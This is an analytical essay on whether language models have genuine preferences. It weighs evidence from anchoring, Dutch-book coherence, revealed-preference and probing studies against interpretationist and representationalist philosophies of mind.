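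Their statistical test covered whole sets of choices. If a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. All the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. But the rule assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, while Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. If a model's choices about one outcome are very noisy, it picks that outcome close to half the time against any alternative, which can break the rule even if all the outcomes fit a single ranking. Cycles like the one with the athlete are therefore stronger evidence against a single utility function than the test result is.

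Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several rankings, each orderly in itself, and that every answer comes from one of them. Such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, they found the equivalent of 3.9 rankings for GPT-OSS 20B and only one for Gemma 4 31B. But they also found the equivalent of 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations. Cities have a correct order by population, so the extra rankings there are presumably mistakes, and a better fit with several rankings doesn't show that a model has several sets of values.

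### Probabilities that don't add up

Researchers have also varied irrelevant details and checked whether a set of answers still fits together, using probabilities rather than valuations. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) had 15 models estimate the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00 percent for one range and 38.33 percent for the next, which add up to 78.33 percent, but it gave 81.67 percent for the two combined. Someone betting at these odds could buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range, and make money whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

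The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so randomness wasn't the main cause of the profit, at least for that model. Irrelevant notes made its answers less consistent with one another, in some cases increasing the profit about tenfold. A note giving the user's gut feeling as "around 70%" had one of the largest effects, and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent also had a significant effect.

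These are beliefs, not valuations. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100 percent, so they become incoherent if an anchor raises both. Prices have no fixed total, so an anchor can triple all of them without changing their order or ratios. An anchor that makes a model's probabilities incoherent might therefore leave the structure of its prices intact.

A model's answers can also be coherent without being informative. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150 percent is perfectly coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that models with 3 or 7 billion parameters seemed more coherent than one with 1.5 billion partly because they were "more confidently degenerate". Haiku's votes are likewise consistent but uninformative, because it votes the same way at every price.

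### One context or many

Andrews and Sarkar normally asked about each event in a separate context. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to what rounding alone would produce. The model could see all the events together and make its answers consistent with one another.

If a model prices an average wine at 25 dollars and then a rare one in the same context, it can price the rare wine higher just by comparing it with the first price. If it still prices the rare wine above 25 dollars in a fresh context, where it can't see the earlier price, then either something fixed in training produces the higher price or a cue in the prompt does, such as the word "rare".

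Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its first answer affects whether a model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then asked again, usually with advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed. The questions were factual, but the results suggest that a price list written in one context may look far more consistent than the same prices collected separately.

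Most of the evidence for structure in models' valuations comes from separate contexts, so the structure can't come from models matching their earlier answers. But some tests are more demanding than others. In a forced choice, the model sees both outcomes side by side, which makes people's answers more orderly too. In the water survey, each vote concerned a single policy, so Sonnet 5 put the Level 2 policy above the Level 3 policy without comparing the two prices in any one context.

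Cues in the questions may still explain why a model's answers look orderly. Models tend to give similar scores to questionnaire items that measure the same trait, which looks like a stable disposition. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measured the same traits through the probabilities of the models' responses instead, and scores for one trait varied almost as much as scores for randomly grouped items. The questionnaires' recognizable wording may have led the models to answer consistently. A survey that labels one policy "Level 2" and another "Level 3" gives a model a similar cue about their order.

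### A test of level and structure together

A rerun of the social security experiment with new goods and openly random numbers could test both the level and the structure of a model's valuations if it had two arms. In the first arm, the model prices all the goods one after another in a single context, in an order that varies between runs, and considers the random number only before the first good.

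In the second arm, the model prices each good in a fresh context, after considering the same random number each time. The experimenter then combines the prices into a list.

The three explanations of the human pattern predict different results. The figures below are invented dollar prices for three goods, with the cheapest priced first.

| Explanation | One context, low number | One context, high number | Fresh contexts, low number | Fresh contexts, high number |
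|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first answer creates the value | 18, 36, 72 | 54, 108, 216 | 18, 20, 23 | 54, 60, 69 |
| Preferences are stable | 30, 60, 120 | 30, 60, 120 | 30, 60, 120 | 30, 60, 120 |
| Only the money scale is arbitrary | 18, 36, 72 | 54, 108, 216 | 18, 36, 72 | 54, 108, 216 |

If preferences are stable, the random number does not affect prices in either arm. The other two explanations can predict identical prices in a single context, so only fresh contexts can distinguish them. Every price in a fresh context is a first answer. If a first answer creates the value, these prices stay close to the random number and differ much less between goods. If only the money scale is arbitrary, the same random number sets the same scale each time, and the ratios between prices stay the same.

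Real results would probably fall in between. The drop in the ratios in fresh contexts would then show how much of the order in a single context came from the model matching its own earlier prices.

The experimenter could test this more directly by editing the context to include a first price the model never gave. If the later prices follow the planted price instead of the random number, the model is basing them on precedent. This method resembles the card trick with the photographed faces. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues similarly replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one.

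Supporting the view that only the money scale is arbitrary would also require choices without prices, as in the human experiments. The model would choose between goods in further fresh contexts after seeing the same random numbers. If the view is right, its choices should not depend on which number it saw.

No published study appears to run this test on valuations. Alexander and Kling tested structure in separate contexts but used no irrelevant number. Neither Vaccaro nor Mohammadi tested whether the prices of several goods moved together. Andrews and Sarkar came closest, since they varied both irrelevant numbers and the number of questions in a context, but they changed one thing at a time and asked for probabilities rather than valuations. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 running all 20 of their models.

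## The case that an orderly structure is enough for an attitude

Suppose someone ran this test and a model's prices rose with the random number, but in every fresh context the model priced the rare wine above the average one and picked it when offered both. On one view in philosophy, the model would then prefer the rare wine, even though nothing settles how many dollars it would pay. The general claim is this:

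A system has certain preferences if attributing them to it predicts and explains its choices well enough, even when the level of its valuations is unsettled.

The claim comes from interpretationism, a theory of belief and desire whose best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that someone could suitably interpret as rational, given those beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that this differs sharply from views on which attitudes require consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

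### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson set out his version in a 1973 article, *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined someone who has to interpret a speaker from scratch, without a dictionary and without knowing anything the speaker believes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The interpreter can tell that the speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. He affirms "Es regnet" on some days and denies it on others.
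2. To work out what the sentence means, she needs to know what he believes. To work out what he believes, she needs to know what his sentences mean.
3. She can escape this circle by assuming that he is mostly coherent and mostly right about his surroundings. If he affirms the sentence only when it is raining, it probably means that it is raining.
4. She has to make this assumption. If no interpretation made him largely coherent, she would have no grounds for attributing any beliefs to him, not even strange ones.
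5. A fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about his beliefs, so he has no further beliefs that his behavior could never reveal.

Davidson called the assumption in the third step the principle of charity. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain that he regarded charity as an essential part of interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into two, one about coherence and one about agreement with the facts.

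The need for charity shows at most that an incoherent creature has no attitudes. Concluding that coherence is enough also requires the much more controversial claim that an ideal interpreter would miss nothing. Davidson himself required more than orderly choices. He thought that only a creature able to interpret others has beliefs, and he denied that animals have them. A language model at least produces language, so his reason for excluding animals doesn't automatically exclude it.

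### Dennett's patterns

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behavior we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that such beliefs are real because they are patterns in behavior, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data.

He illustrated this with a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black squares. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the dots that don't fit usually takes fewer. As the picture gets noisier, the list of exceptions grows, until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version and the pattern is gone.

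Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, a simulated grid in which each cell turns on or off at every step depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion such cells. Someone who recognized it as a chess computer could predict what came next by working out the best chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly, but she would save a huge amount of work. Dennett thinks we save as much when we predict that a man will duck because he sees a brick coming, instead of tracing the light to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

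Anchored prices can pass Dennett's test because an irrelevant number can set the level of the prices without destroying the pattern among them. Suppose a student would price six goods differently for each of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, so that a full record of her behavior contains 600 prices. If each pair of digits multiplies all six prices by the same factor, six relative values and 100 multipliers reproduce the record. If the digits shuffled her prices at random, nobody could shorten the record.

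However, a short table of relative values isn't yet a preference. Saying that she prefers the rare wine becomes useful if the ranking also predicts her other choices, such as which bottle she takes when both are free and whether she will swap one for the other.

A person's preferences can follow a ranking that isn't written down anywhere in her head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were real only if the brain contained structures that matched them. Dennett replied that a system can follow a sensible rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. On his view, a model could prefer one wine to another without storing a ranked list of wines.

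### Predicting a model from what it believes

*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) applies interpretationism to language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's definition, which says that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Under this definition, to show that a model has attitudes, one only has to show that such a hypothesis predicts its actions well enough.

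Smolin and Wilder tested this for beliefs. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do, such as whether to test the patient. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on one hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

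For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the remaining answers correctly in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so a single degree of belief seems to capture most of what the answers had in common.

Some of the weaker models showed something like coherent arbitrariness in their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder phrased the same decision in several equivalent ways. For example, telling a model to test anyone whose risk is above 33 percent is equivalent to telling it to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test. Weaker models' answers could sometimes reflect the same underlying belief across phrasings, but on a different numerical scale. Such a model could rank the patients by risk in the same order each time and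 still start testing at a different level of risk.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for predicting what capable models do in these settings, but they leave open whether interpretationism is the right theory of belief. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept their conclusion. An interpretationist thinks that if the concept is useful enough, that is all it takes for the model to have beliefs. The evidence on preferences is less unified, but a single ranking also predicts many of the choices that more capable models make.

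### Utilities and temperatures

An attitude could be real even if the numbers attached to it are arbitrary, as temperature shows. Air at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as air at 10, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice as large as the step from 10 to 20 on both scales (in Fahrenheit, 36 degrees against 18). The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but the order of temperatures and the ratios between such steps are facts about the air.

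Utility works the same way. A representation theorem is a proof that if someone's choices meet certain conditions, numbers exist that describe those choices. In the best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the choices are between gambles. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must be transitive. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in place of A. And no outcome can be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If her choices meet these conditions, one can give every outcome a utility such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

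To find the utilities, let having no wine count as 0 and the rare wine as 1. Offer her either the average wine for certain or a gamble that gives her the rare wine with some probability and otherwise nothing. If she finds the two equally good when the probability is 60 percent, the average wine has a utility of 0.6. Somebody else could count no wine as 32 and the rare wine as 212. The average wine would then be 140, and the new numbers would predict exactly the same choices. Any scale of the form

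> new utility = a × old utility + b, where a is greater than 0

describes her equally well. Asking which of these numbers is her real utility for the wine is like asking whether the air is really at 20 degrees or at 68.

The method assumes that she believes the stated probabilities. In ordinary choices, an interpreter doesn't know what people believe. A student who refuses a bottle at 25 dollars may dislike wine, or may like it and suspect that this bottle has gone bad. Davidson describes a choice as generally the product of how much we value its possible consequences and how strongly we believe they will follow. He cites Frank Ramsey, who found a way to separate the two. Suppose she doesn't care whether a coin lands heads or tails, and is indifferent between getting the rare wine on heads and getting it on tails. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. An interpreter can use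 that coin to measure what she values, then use those values to measure her other beliefs.

Lepore and Ludwig trace Davidson's theory of meaning partly to his work on decision theory and measurement at Stanford in the 1950s. Davidson later compared rival interpretations of a speaker to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett thought this made the differences between interpretations look too small. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well over the years, but sometimes one expects her to order the steak and the other the lobster. Each is right in some of these cases and dismisses the rest as noise. Dennett argues there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs.

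Anchored prices resemble Dennett's example more than Davidson's. If one interpreter says that a student values a bottle of wine at 12 dollars and another says 25, the interpreters disagree about whether she will buy it at 20, because a price compares the wine with everything else she could buy. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by contrast, never changes a forecast. The measurement argument shows that a preference can be real without having one true number, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary price is merely an arbitrary unit. A third interpreter who knew about the anchor would predict the student's choices better than either of the others. This interpreter's description would include a ranking of the wines and a rule for how the digits affect the level of the prices, but no single price that the student really has in mind.

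### The same standard for people and models

Nearly all the MIT students priced the rare wine higher than the other, and it seems natural to say that they preferred it, even though their prices followed their social security numbers. If a model's prices follow the same pattern, it seems unfair to demand more of the model. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, raises a similar question about language in general, since we would assume that people who produced the same outputs as models wanted to give cooperative answers and believed they were doing so. Smolin and Wilder note that the inconsistencies people cite as evidence against beliefs in models also occur in humans.

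The strength of this argument depends on why we attribute a preference to the student. If the pattern in her choices is the whole reason, then a model with the same pattern has a preference too. But only an interpretationist has to accept that the pattern is the whole reason. For everyone else, the argument mainly puts the burden on those who accept the student's preference but deny the model's to identify a relevant difference.

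A clerk who reads prices off a list will price the rare wine above the average one, whatever the list's overall level. We don't conclude that he prefers it, because the order of his prices comes from the list and not from his own tastes. So the fairer standard for attributing an attitude seems to be a similar pattern with a similar explanation. A model that predicts what shoppers would pay is in the same position as the clerk, since accurate predictions have the same structure as the shoppers' own prices.

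Attributing preferences to a model can't require that its orderly prices have the same detailed explanation as people's. People attributed preferences to one another long before anyone had a theory of anchoring, and psychologists still disagree about what produces the human pattern. It would be more reasonable to require that whatever puts a model's prices in order also guides the choices it makes for itself, rather than for an imagined customer, when no price is involved.

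An interpretationist could reply that more behavior would show anyway that the clerk doesn't prefer the rare wine, since he drinks beer at home and would swap the rare bottle for a six-pack. On this view, explanations matter only because they help us guess what a system would do in situations we haven't observed. If the clerk chose the rare wine in every situation, we would probably say he preferred it, even without knowing why he chose it.

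### A ranking and a range

The most defensible version of the claim is that a person or model has a ranking of goods and a range of prices, but no exact price. The invented example below shows how one person or model would price three goods after a low or a high anchor.

| | After the low anchor | After the high anchor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wine | 10 | 30 | 10 to 30 |
| Chocolates | 15 | 25 | 15 to 25 |
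| Rare wine | 20 | 60 | 20 to 60 |

The system would buy the average wine for less than 10 dollars and refuse it above 30, whichever anchor it had seen. Between 10 and 30 dollars, its decision depends on the anchor, so it has no settled attitude toward such an offer. It prefers the rare wine to the other two goods because it gives the rare wine the highest price under both anchors. It has no settled preference between the average wine and the chocolates because their order changes with the anchor.

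The system never prices the average wine above the rare one under the same anchor. The price ranges alone would not show this preference, because they overlap from 20 to 30 dollars. We should therefore attribute to the system the set of price lists it might produce. Its attitude consists only of what stays the same across those lists.

Much of this has to remain a guess for a person, but researchers can measure a model's range, as Mohammadi did by rewording the questions about flights. The range tends to widen as they try more wordings, though, and a few odd wordings can determine both ends. Researchers also have to decide which changes are irrelevant and which are reasons to pay less, such as a tight budget.

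It also matters whether a preference belongs to the underlying model or to an instance of it, which Smolin and Wilder describe as the model together with a particular context. They found that a model's beliefs can change meaningfully as it reasons, so two instances may believe different things. If preferences belong to instances, two contexts with different anchors may contain two systems with different prices, much as two students have different prices, and neither price need be unsettled. If preferences belong to the underlying model, the two price lists are possible answers from one system, and only the ranking they share is its preference.

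Attributing a range makes the claim easier to defend, but the range can't be arbitrarily wide. If we can say only that a system would pay between 1 and 1,000 dollars for a bottle, we can predict almost nothing about whether it will buy one. By the interpretationists' own standard, we would then have little reason to attribute a willingness to pay, though we might still attribute a preference for one bottle over another.

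### Thermostats and lookup tables

Many people think interpretationism makes attitudes too easy to have. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Dennett's view that "any system" whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the fullest sense. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder. We could predict this perfectly by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is too cold.

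We can predict a thermostat just as well, and just as briefly, by saying that it switches the heating on below 20 degrees as by saying that it wants the room warm. Attributing a desire to it therefore saves no work, whereas for a chess computer it saves trillions of calculations. It also leads us to expect the wrong behaviour, because someone who wants a warm room will close an open window, and a thermostat only controls the heating. If a language model only ever produced an orderly ranking of two bottles of wine, attributing a preference to it would be no more useful. The case for attributing preferences to a model depends on how many different choices they help us predict.

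Interpretationists can also accept that attitudes are common. Lederman and Mahowald emphasize that their view allows very simple creatures to have them. On this view, it is easier to believe that a model prefers the rare wine, but the claim implies less, since the model could have that preference without being conscious or particularly intelligent.

A lookup table is a harder case, because its behavior can be as complex as we like. A table could list a reply to every possible prompt, and the replies could happen to match those of someone who prefers the rare wine. No real model works this way, because even for prompts of 20 tokens, with 50,000 possible tokens, the table would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model with billions of weights has to produce orderly answers to new prompts in some more compact way. But for anyone who thinks the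 table has no preferences, it is still a counterexample to the claim that an orderly structure is enough for an attitude.

Whether an interpretationist has to attribute preferences to the table depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter may use only behavior, with David Lewis, whose interpreter may use all the physical facts about a system. Davidson's interpreter can't tell the table from a person who gives the same replies. Lewis's interpreter can see that the entry for the price of the rare wine has no connection to the entry for choosing between the bottles, so someone could change either without affecting the other. If a person prefers the rare wine, one would expect a change of taste to affect both the price they give and the bottle they choose.

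Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter version of Dennett's test that also takes the system itself into account. The test measures how difficult it is to interpret the system faithfully as having a given pattern. In a clear case, a short computer program should be enough to do the interpreting. This rules out interpretations in which the interpreter supplies the pattern. With a long enough codebook, one could read a game of chess into the ripples on a pond, but the moves would come from the codebook.

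Requiring the right kind of inner organization wouldn't necessarily exclude language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine models' internal representations as well as their dispositions to act, and they argue that models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. But anyone who uses this requirement to exclude the lookup table has given up the original claim that orderly choices are enough for an attitude. Something inside the system would also have to connect those choices in the right way, and a list of prices can't show whether it does.

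## The case that an orderly structure is not enough

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, so a sensible response to prices doesn't require any preferences.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, works through the case of two goods. A shopper spends her whole budget on wine and cheese, and chance determines what share of it goes to wine. If every share is equally likely, she spends half on wine on average, so

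> average bottles of wine = budget ÷ (2 × price of wine)

In the invented figures below, a piece of cheese always costs 5 dollars.

| Price of wine | Budget | Most wine she can buy | Average wine | Average cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 90 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 9 |

When the price of wine doubles, she buys half as much on average, because she can afford less of it. In the last row, her budget has risen to 90 dollars, just enough to buy her old average basket at the new price, but she still buys less wine than before. Economists expect both responses from someone with settled tastes, and her averages are exactly those of a person who likes to spend half her money on each good. Peck shows that the shares needn't be equally likely, because demand falls as the price rises under any random rule that, on average, spends something on both goods.

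Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker hadn't really removed rationality from his account, because Becker's consumers still take prices as given. This objection may matter for explaining markets, but a shopper can pay the price on the label without having any taste for wine. The essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that budgets explain what is usually credited to preferences, so we can't infer from market prices and quantities how well off people's purchases make them.

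Ariely and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own subjects. Ordinal utility ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another, and it requires only that people choose consistently. Ariely and colleagues argue that it can describe people's choices correctly in some narrow circumstances without revealing preferences "in any nonvacuous sense".

Ariely and colleagues also apply their account to crime. Sudden, well-publicized increases in punishment reduce crime for a while, but comparisons between places with different levels of punishment show little or no effect. They infer that the usual amount of crime doesn't reflect a settled trade-off between the gains from crime and the punishment for it.

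### A random shopper's individual choices

The best reply to Becker's example is that random choosers look sensible only on average. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed that she likes the first at least as much. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the standard test of such choices, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). It rules out sets of choices like the following, which reveal each basket to be better than the other.

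| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of wine | 10 | 5 |
| Price of cheese | 5 | 10 |
| She buys | 5 wine, 2 cheese | 2 wine, 5 cheese |
| Cost of her basket | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | 45 | 45 |

Each week she pays 60 dollars for a basket when she could have bought the other week's basket for 45 and kept 15 dollars. No stable taste for wine and cheese explains both choices. A trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs 45 dollars and sell it to her in the week when she pays 60.

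At these prices, a shopper who splits her budget at random, with every share equally likely, contradicts herself in one out of nine pairs of weeks on average. Her chance of getting through 20 such pairs without a contradiction is below 10 percent. Yet her average baskets, 3 wine and 6 cheese in the first week and 6 wine and 3 cheese in the second, do not contradict each other. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choosers of this kind as the rival hypothesis.

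Language models have done well on such tests. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. They scored its choices with an index that equals 1 when the choices contain no contradictions and falls as the contradictions become more costly. The shopper in the table would score 0.75. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four domains, higher than people in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that tests with more goods and budgets could be harder to pass.

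Passing the GARP test rules out random choice, but some choices made without preference still pass. A shopper who always spends exactly half her money on wine, out of habit, will never violate GARP. By Afriat's theorem, choices pass the test if and only if some utility function fits them, and usually many do. An interpretationist may be satisfied with that if the function predicts enough of her other choices. Everyone else still has to ask whether any of those functions describes something the shopper wants.

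The MIT students also differ from random shoppers because they can remember their earlier choices and keep new ones consistent with them. Their arbitrariness would show up only if one person's choices under several anchors were tested together. Researchers can run this test on a model by collecting its choices in fresh contexts, where it can't see its earlier ones.

A defender might object that the choices then don't come from a single agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, and that results for language models vary with the prompt, model, version and domain. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made it violate GARP substantially more often, and suggests testing each role separately. Separate tests are reasonable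 for roles, since an economist and a biotechnologist may want different things, but it's harder to argue that a random number in the prompt creates a different agent.

### A price is also a comparison

A price compares a good with everything else money can buy, so the level of a system's prices isn't arbitrary the way the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is.

Suppose a system prices a bottle of wine at 15 dollars in one context and 50 in another, and prices a better bottle higher in both. The order of the two bottles is stable, but 25 dollars in cash ranks above the first bottle in one context and below it in the other. If lunch costs 25 dollars and the system would pay that in both contexts, it will give up the wine for lunch in the first and may give up lunch for the wine in the second. The arbitrary price level is therefore itself a kind of disorder, which can't be seen by comparing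 only the prices of the two bottles.

A trader can profit from this. Suppose the system buys whenever a bottle costs less than the system's current valuation and sells whenever someone offers more. The trader starts with one bottle, and the system starts with 100 dollars.

| System's current price | Trade | System's money | System's bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None yet | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | Buys the bottle for 45 | 55 | 1 |
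| 15 | Sells the bottle for 20 | 75 | 0 |
| 50 | Buys the bottle for 45 | 30 | 1 |
| 15 | Sells the bottle for 20 | 50 | 0 |

Every trade is a gain of 5 dollars by the system's own price at the time, but after four trades the system has lost half its money and has no wine.

To profit from inconsistent prices at an owner's expense, the trader has to buy from and sell to the same owner. If an MIT student with low digits sells a bottle to one with high digits, both get a deal they like. A single student who remembers her price is also fairly safe, because she won't buy at 45 dollars and then sell at 20. But if a company runs one model in thousands of separate contexts that all spend from the same account, the model can buy at 45 dollars in one context and sell at 20 in another.

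Small models already show a similar weakness in their probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports experiments in which models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters judged the same claims as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. Someone could buy a bet on a claim at a model's odds in one format, sell it at the same model's odds in the other, and make a guaranteed profit. The average profit ranged from about 2 to 15 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model.

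### A system that may decline

The reply is that a system without an exact price doesn't have to trade as if it had one. It can buy the bottle below 15 dollars, sell it above 50, and otherwise keep whatever it has. The trader then can't buy the bottle from the system for 20 dollars or sell it back for 45. The Becker procedure required subjects in the 2003 experiments to name a single figure, so their exact prices may partly be products of the method.

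A range protects the system only if it is fairly stable. If the system buys below 15 dollars and sells above 20 in one context, but buys below 40 and sells above 50 in another, the trader can buy the bottle from it for 21 dollars in the first context and sell it back for 39 in the second. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* restates the corresponding rule that probability ranges prevent a guaranteed loss if and only if one coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them. For the bottle, some single price must lie within the range in every context.

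The system must also be careful about the trades it makes inside the range. Suppose it prefers a rare bottle to an average one but has no settled view of whether either is better or worse than 25 dollars. If it sells its rare bottle for 25 dollars and then spends the money on an average one, it ends up with a bottle it likes less. It could avoid this by refusing any trade that isn't clearly an improvement.

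Such a system would be safe but would miss many good deals, and what it ended up with would depend heavily on what it started with. The reply therefore successfully defends the ranking of the wines but not an exact willingness to pay, and it doesn't help a system that has to answer every offer with a price.

### An inner state behind the answers

Even if no trader can exploit a system, its orderly choices may not come from preferences. Representationalist philosophers think that an attitude requires an inner state that represents something and helps cause what the system does. On this view, a stable ranking of wines is at best evidence of a preference, and we need to find out what produces the ranking.

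In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for such a state in the case of belief. They look inside the model because the usual methods of inferring beliefs from behavior work badly on models. We can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking her to bet a dollar on one of them, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model.

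They usually do this with a probe, a small separate program that tries to work out from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein require what the probe finds to meet these criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings of a claim.
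- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works in different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use all come in degrees. Accuracy applies only to beliefs, since a taste for rare wine is neither true nor false. The coherence requirement that probabilities add up also applies only to beliefs, but the counterpart for preferences is that choices should be transitive and shouldn't change with the wording. Uniformity and use apply easily to preferences. The same inner state should reflect how much the system likes a wine, a keyboard or a quiet room, and it should guide choices as well as prices.

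A system with arbitrary price levels could meet all the criteria that apply to preferences, as long as the irrelevant number affects only how it converts liking into dollars. Its ranking would be coherent, and a single inner measure of liking could guide its choices everywhere. Its exact prices would still be incoherent, because they would change with a number that has no bearing on the wine. If the number changed the liking itself, or if the system had no measure of liking until it named a first price, there would be no stable inner state to find. If the prices are meant as estimates of what shops charge, they should also be judged on accuracy, and an arbitrary level fails that test.

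Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why coherence alone doesn't show that a probe has found what a model treats as true. The probe might instead pick out sentences that most Westerners believe. These would also be largely coherent, and on well-known facts they would rarely differ from the sentences the model treats as true. Similarly, a state that tracks which wine most shoppers would pay more for could be as orderly as a preference of the model's own.

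Accuracy alone can also mislead. One team's probes identified true statements over 80 percent of the time, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

The later paper *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four criteria to several models, with more encouraging results. In large models, it found internal states that tracked truth well, and changing those states reliably changed the models' behavior. The states were moderately coherent, and they were consistent across subjects when the probes had been trained on varied data. The study concerns beliefs, so it shows only that a similar search for preferences could succeed.

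To run such a search, researchers could train a probe on a model's inner state to predict which of two goods the model will choose when no price is involved. They could then put a random number in the prompt and see whether the model's prices change while the probe's output stays the same. Finally, they could alter the inner state directly. If that state is a preference, both the model's choices and its prices should change to match.

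### The standard we apply to people

Nobody demands this kind of evidence from people, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that we have long done well without it. They also accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations of truth. Their criteria are mainly a practical response to limited behavioral evidence, not a definition of belief.

Researchers have more behavior to study now than in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models don't engage in long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks, and researchers can observe which tasks they start when given a choice. Smolin and Wilder's test for beliefs, for example, used only the models' answers.

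This reply is convincing against anyone who wants proof of an inner state before attributing any attitude, but it doesn't make the inner state irrelevant. We don't demand that proof from other people partly because they resemble us, so we can assume that something like our own liking for wine lies behind their choice of it. Models are built differently and don't share our evolutionary history, so when a model gives the same answers as a person, it is less safe to assume that the answers have the same kind of cause.

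### Coherence from extreme confidence

Researchers can also overestimate how much order there is. Suppose a model judges three claims about mountains: A is higher than B, B is higher than C, and A is higher than C. An unsure model might give the first two a probability of 60 percent each and the third 15 percent. These probabilities are incoherent because the first two imply at least 20 percent for the third. A model that gives all three claims 100 percent is coherent, even if C is the highest mountain.

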